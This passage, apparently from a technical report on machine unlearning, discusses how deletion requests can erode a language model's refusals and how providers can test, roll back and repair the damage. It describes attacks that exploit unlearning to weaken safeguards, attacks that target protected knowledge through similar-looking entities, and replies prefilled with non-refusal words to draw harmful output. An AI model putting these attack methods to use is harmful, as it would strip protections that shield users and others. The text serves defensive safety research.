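Damage from small updates can add up, and a test against the original model is much more likely to detect it than a test against the previous version. Suppose ten updates each lower the refusal rate by one point, from 95% to 85% in total. With 432 separate prompts per model, a test would detect the first one-point drop only about one time in ten. Comparing the tenth version with the original gives an expected z-score of about 5, so the test is almost certain to detect the loss.

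The provider should therefore choose one approved model as the reference and replace it only deliberately, such as when its policy on what to refuse changes. It should also keep the same judge, or have any new judge rescore the old replies.

Keeping the original model is a privacy risk, since its weights still hold whatever people have asked the provider to forget. For the regression test, the provider can instead store the original model's replies to the test prompts, which are mostly refusals and unlikely to contain personal details.

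### Rolling back

If an update fails the test, the provider can keep the old weights in use, or restore them if the new version is already public. Restoring them brings back the earlier model with all its refusals, though nobody seems to have published an experiment on rollback after unlearning.

Restoring the model from before the update also brings back everything the update was meant to remove, including data from people whose requests did not cause the problem. To honor those requests, the provider has to set aside the suspicious ones and run unlearning again on the rest. If a single request in a batch of 64 caused the damage, the provider could find it in six rounds by repeatedly splitting the batch in half and testing each half. This search may fail if the damage came from many small requests that seem harmless on their own.

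Rollback works only for copies that the provider controls. A provider that has published its weights can withdraw the damaged version but can't delete it from other people's computers.

### Retraining or adjusting the model

A provider that wants to keep the update can try to teach the model to refuse again. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that this can take surprisingly little data. They fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful questions and answers, then trained each model for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, selected from 256 candidates.

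Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, adjust the weights to make harmful answers less likely while changing other behavior as little as possible. The adjustment is

change in weights = H⁻¹g,

where g is the direction that most quickly increases the model's loss on harmful answers. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on retained examples curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse produces larger steps in directions that hardly affect the retained examples and smaller steps elsewhere. H would be far too large to compute for a whole language model, so Bach and colleagues approximate it for a small set of added weights. Their method is itself a form of unlearning, with harmful answers as the forget set.

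The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that drew harmful replies.

| Repair and model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| One refusal, Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| One refusal, Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Curvature-aware, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Curvature-aware, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
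| Curvature-aware, Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The table can't show which repair is better. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless instructions, which did much less damage before any repair, and the two groups used different prompts and judges.

After the one-refusal repair, all three models gave fewer harmful replies than they had originally. They may have become safer, or they may now refuse too much. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues list don't include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a provider using this repair should also run a test such as XSTest.

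The curvature-aware repair also looks less complete under a harder test. Bach and colleagues started the models' replies with four words or word fragments that didn't belong to a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful replies to 47.4% of the prompts before fine-tuning, 78.4% after it and 63.0% after the repair. The repair recovered only about half of the lost resistance, though it had seemed to recover almost all of it in the ordinary test. A regression test should therefore include some prompts with replies started this way.

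Both groups repaired fine-tuned models, and their methods might not work as well after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues report that the training signal from refusals lies in a few main directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful fine-tuning. This is encouraging because unlearning refusals also pushes against this signal. Bach and colleagues' method depends on a finding that fine-tuning on harmless data barely changes how a model's possible harmful answers rank by likelihood. Unlearning refusals directly changes the model's behavior on harmful prompts, so it might disturb that ranking.

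After any repair, the provider should rerun the regression test and check that the repair hasn't restored the data that people asked to have removed.

### Can a deletion request wait for a safety test?

Song and colleagues doubt that repeating safety training would solve the problem in practice. They argue that doing so after every request takes too much computing power, whereas deletion is urgent because the model might reveal private or harmful information in the meantime. Their attack exploits the period after a deletion and before the provider repeats safety training.

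But users are exposed to that gap only if the provider releases the new model before testing it. Until then, the old model can stay in service with its refusals intact, while a filter blocks the text someone wants removed. The test is short. At two replies a second, 2,400 prompts take 20 minutes, and a person can review 200 doubtful replies in less than four hours at a minute each. Anthropic, for example, says it answers privacy requests within a month, and the test would take a small part of that time.

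Repair may also be faster than Song and colleagues expected. Zhang and colleagues repaired a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in one or two minutes of computing time. They also repaired a GPT-4.1 model whose refusals had been weakened by fine-tuning on database queries. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and ten examples, the minimum the service accepts, they reduced its rate of harmful replies from 12.4% to zero.

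The objection is stronger when a filter can't block the text reliably. A filter can easily recognize a phone number, but a false story about someone can be worded in many ways. The provider might then have to choose between leaving that person exposed for another day and releasing a model it hasn't tested. Waiting is usually better, since a model that stops refusing could harm many more people.

### What do separate filters add?

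An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each reply before it reaches the user. If these filters are separate programs, unlearning can't damage them, so they still offer some protection when the model's own refusals disappear.

Records from output filters can also reveal a problem that the regression test missed. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, and its filter catches 80% of unsafe replies. If the share of unsafe replies rises from 5% to 10% after an update, the filter will block 800 replies a day instead of 400. The provider could notice this within a day and roll the model back.

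The filter doesn't cancel out the damage. In the same example, unsafe replies that reach users double from 100 to 200. Song and colleagues cite research in which carefully written prompts got past the safeguards, and in their own test GPT-4o became more harmful even with OpenAI's protections running. Filters are useful as a second layer but a poor reason to release a model that has failed its regression test.

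### Estimating the damage in advance

A provider could also try to predict what a request will damage before carrying it out. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme for this in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, after finding that requests to forget some entities, such as companies, medical terms or groups of people, could make a model forget others. Their attacker asked the provider to remove entities that the model represented much like the real target, even if they seemed unrelated to it. This damaged the model's knowledge of the target far more than an equally large request to remove random entities did.

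One defense starts with a list of entities the provider wants to protect. Before unlearning, it compares the model's activations for each of these with its activations for the entities in the request, after removing patterns common to all the entities. If the cosine similarity reaches 0.9 in any layer, it marks the protected entity as at risk.

After unlearning, the provider trains the model on correct answers about the entities at risk. This could also revive what the request removed, so the scheme changes the direction of training. Let v be the gradient for restoring a protected entity and u the gradient for restoring a requested one. If they point in similar directions, the scheme replaces v with

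v − (v·u / ‖u‖²)u,

which takes away the part that would help to restore the requested entity. It also keeps training the model to forget the requested entities and pushes apart the overlapping activations.

Li and colleagues had another model score answers for correctness from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over three kinds of entity and two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO.

| Model and entities | Original | After unlearning | After repair |
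|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, protected | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, requested | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, protected | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, requested | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The scheme restored most of the protected knowledge, but in Llama it also restored some of what the provider had been asked to delete. In the worst case, with general facts and NPO, more than half of the forgotten knowledge came back.

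Li and colleagues also tried checking only the model's answers for damage after unlearning. With a single question about each entity, this missed 25% to 35% of the entities their scheme had marked as at risk. With three kinds of question, it missed 5% to 18%. Some of the missed entities may not have been damaged, since overlap shows only a risk. Still, the improvement from asking more questions suggests that regression tests should include prompts worded in several ways.

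All these results are about factual knowledge, so it is a conjecture that the scheme would also protect refusals. The nearest evidence is a single example in which the original Llama refused to help a spammer describe Nintendo as a medical technology company. The model complied after the attack, and after the repair it replied that Nintendo was not a medical technology company. That reply may show only that the repair restored the model's factual knowledge about Nintendo, rather than its refusal behavior.

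A version for refusals could check whether an unlearning request overlaps with any subject on a list of those the model should refuse. Mushtaq and colleagues found that refusals spill over between subjects with similar activations, which gives some reason to think this might work. The check would be most useful for requests that target something else and weaken refusals by accident.

If the request consists of refusals, the provider would be trying to restore the behavior it had agreed to remove, so v and u would be nearly identical. When they are equal, the formula gives v − v = 0, and nothing remains of the repair training.
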